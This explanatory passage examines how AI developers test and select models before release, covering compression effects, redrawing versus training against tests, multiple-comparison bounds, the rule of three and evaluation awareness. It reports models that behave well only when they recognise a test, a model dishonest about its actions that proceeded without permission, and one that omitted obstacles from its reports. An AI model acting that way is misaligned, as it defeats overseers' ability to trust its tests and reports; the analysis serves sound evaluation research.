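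Stronger compression had a larger effect. Zhang and Chu ran a second, larger model with its weights and calculations reduced to eight bits. On the employment task, the share of people it selected rose from 45% to 54%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points, which was enough to pass a test with a limit of 5 points. But when they adjusted the cutoff so that the compressed model selected as many people as before, it failed the test again. All the verdicts that changed in their study were too close to the limit to be statistically secure.

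### Tested snapshots and released models

Published safety results may come from a different checkpoint, or snapshot, than the one people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, while outside evaluators test different versions, including some without harmlessness training. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block some dangerous uses, so each section also states which model Anthropic tested.

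METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published observations of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it had made on September 23. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that it wasn't the final version. Even small changes late in training can affect safety. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which models that shared all but the last 1% of their pretraining still differed in their refusals after identical safety training.

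## Testing and selecting the model that is deployed

Developers usually test candidate models, discard some and deploy one, which changes the lottery. If a developer redraws until a model passes a test, the deployed model comes from the original lottery restricted to models that pass. As with a quantilizer, this can multiply the average harm by at most one over the pass rate. For example, if 20% of draws pass and 1 draw in 1,000 has a hidden defect, at most 1 in 200 passing models has it. That worst case occurs when every defective model passes. Testing makes the defect rarer only if the test can detect it.

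### Redrawing, or training against the test

Alignment researchers have argued over an example in which a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned AI system, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer has a test that is correct 90% of the time, for both aligned and misaligned models.

Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it only at the end, and starts again with another idea if the model fails. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned, and 90 from each group would pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so the test raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs five or six attempts on average.

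The developer could instead penalize models during training for failing the test. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then remove the failure with a tiny change that leaves the model misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10% are aligned.

The 10% is a guess about how training would go, but the 50% follows from Bayes' rule:

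odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models).

The ratio in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Redrawing helps much less when fewer ideas work and the test is weaker. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, or a 2% chance of alignment. Five independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 24%, because their likelihood ratios multiply.

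The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, they all come from one research community, so they may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps redrawing will eventually get a pass in either case, so this policy produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. The chance that a passing model is aligned also falls sharply with each earlier failure. It is 50% if the first attempt passes, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two.

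Defenders of redrawing reply that this case is extreme, and that testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't. If there is a 25% chance that 40% of the ideas work and a 75% chance that none do, the average is still 10%, but redrawing until a model passes raises the chance of alignment to 21%.

Critics also doubt that training and testing are clearly separate. Developers look at how earlier models scored before choosing what to try next, so the test gradually shapes the models. The reply is that this still involves much more blind trial and error than adjusting a model's weights does. In ordinary machine learning, developers who use held-back data to choose between models sometimes overfit to it, but far less than to their training data.

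Training against the test can be better than redrawing. If it raised the share of aligned models to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from redrawing. The choice depends mainly on whether the penalty changes a model's goals or only teaches it to pass. Early in training, a weak model may be unable to fake the right behavior, so the penalty may push it towards the right goals. A more capable model could pass without having those goals. The choice also depends on cost, because a developer who can afford only one large training run can't redraw.

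Both effects seem to have occurred in an experiment on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how researchers working with OpenAI trained the models against a single type of covert behavior and then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, so the training improved behavior well beyond the type it targeted. But the models also became more likely to mention that they were being tested, from 2.3% to 4.5% of cases for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think this awareness probably caused part of the improvement.

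### Keeping the best of several draws

Even a test that measures the right thing can give a misleading result by chance, and the risk grows with the number of candidates a developer tests. Suppose a guarantee fails with probability δ for each drawn model. By the union bound, which the Occam's razor method also uses, the probability that at least one of *k* guarantees fails is at most *k*δ, whether or not the failures are independent. Replacing δ with δ/*k* in each guarantee keeps this probability at or below δ, so the developer can then choose any of the *k* models.

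Dividing δ by the number of candidates widens the margin only slightly, because the margin in most bounds depends on the logarithm of δ. If the developer tests *k* candidates on *n* cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ no candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than √(ln(*k*/δ)/(2*n*)). The table uses 10,000 test cases and a δ of 5%.

| Candidates tested | Margin above the measured error rate |
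|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 points |

A disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound covers only one draw, but the same correction extends it to the best of several draws. For the spam filters, keeping the best of 20 draws raises the margin from 2.8 to 3.0 points.

A selected model's test result can be misleading if nobody accounts for how many candidates were tested. Suppose a lender trains the same model with 20 random seeds and has to keep the gap between two groups' acceptance rates below 5 points. The true gaps average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2 across seeds. The lender measures each gap on 500 people from each group, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If these errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 3 points on average, so the lender can usually find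 a seed that passes. But that model's true gap will be about 8 points on average, because most of its apparent advantage over the other seeds comes from measurement error.

If the lender reports only the winning seed, the usual 95% upper limit on its gap is about 8 points, and the true gap exceeds that limit almost half the time instead of 5%. The correction for 20 candidates raises the limit to about 12 points.

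Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this problem "D-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. The name alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that looks statistically significant. A developer can do it without meaning to, by searching for the least discriminatory model and trusting the score used to select it.

The count of candidates should include abandoned runs, earlier checkpoints and every change of settings that the developer tested on the same data. If the developer uses each result to choose the next candidate, the count should also include the candidates that other results would have led to. After 20 rounds in which the developer learns only whether a model passed, there are about a million of these, so the margin is 2.9 points instead of 1.7. Adjusting weights directly on the test cases reveals far more information than these pass-or-fail results,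 which makes this kind of bound useless. The difference between training and testing is therefore one of degree, and the union bound gives a rough measure of how far a developer's testing has become training.

The developer can avoid correcting for the number of candidates by retesting the selected model on data that wasn't used to select it. Neither the correction nor the retest helps if the test is flawed. A misaligned model that reliably passes the test will pass again on new data, and the correction won't reveal the misalignment.

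### How many clean trials are enough

Once the developer has chosen a model, its failure rate no longer depends on the lottery, and the developer can measure it directly. If the model fails on a share *p* of tasks, the probability that *n* independent trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 20 is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

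The developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is at most 1 in a million. If one of *n* trials fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials.

A developer who tests 20 candidates and keeps one with a clean record needs about 6,000 trials of each to support the same failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000. With only 3,000 trials of each, the developer could easily keep a bad model, since each candidate that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of a clean record.

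Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a million failures a day, and a rate of 1 in a million still means 1,000. For rarer failures, developers also rely on other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, and auditing them by trying to provoke bad behavior.

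### What the rule of three assumes

The trials must be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 300 prompts with ten attempts at each, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the repeats add no information. The developer then has 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%.

The test inputs must also resemble the inputs users will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one way to do this, in which developers take real conversations with a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model write the next response. The inputs then come from ordinary use, and developers can cover more of that use largely by simulating more conversations.

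OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Having no failures on that many independent tasks would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 18,000, but the model did have some failures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison supports a claim that the new model is safer than the old one on such tasks, but it doesn't show that serious misbehavior is extremely rare.

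OpenAI acknowledges that these simulations represent only risks that are common enough in current use. They can easily miss a danger that arises once in a million conversations, or one that appears only when people start using a new model for new purposes. The 3/*n* limit also doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who searches for prompts that cause failures isn't sampling from ordinary use.

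Finally, the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test cases as tests and always behaves well on those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognizes every test, none of the trials show how it behaves in use.

This is already a practical problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on an experiment that suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being tested. Suppressing it led to a moderate increase in the model's misaligned behavior, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. OpenAI finds that conversations resembling real use seem to reduce models' awareness of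 being tested significantly.

Selecting a model by its test results can make the problem worse. Suppose 1% of candidates behave well only because they recognize the test, so they always pass, while the others pass 5% of the time. About 17% of the models that pass are then deceptive. If the developer makes the test stricter and only 1% of the others pass, that share rises to about 50%. A stricter test is still useful for finding ordinary faults, but the developer needs separate evidence that the selected model didn't recognize the test.

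### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release the following month. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help, but did worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

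Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar". Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior. Models A and B present the same conflict between completing tasks and staying safe. OpenAI applied its standard to the one model it meant to deploy, so a safer model's record couldn't make up for this one's failures.

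*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Outsiders have a further reason for concern, because they can't use the union bound to correct for the number of candidates a company tested unless the company publishes that number.

Discarding a finished model resembles the redrawing policy in the alignment example, but OpenAI didn't then pick another idea at random. Zeff reports that the company planned to work on making future models safer. It had already built alignment into the training of GPT-6 Astra, and it describes improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Such changes may produce models that are more aligned or just better at passing the tests.

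To judge between these explanations, outsiders need to know whether training targeted the same behavior as the tests. OpenAI gave some of this information for GPT-6 Astra. It revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. The model can't have trained on those tests, although it may have trained on something similar. The revised card also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

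The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on its data and training. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, which makes its good scores weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.
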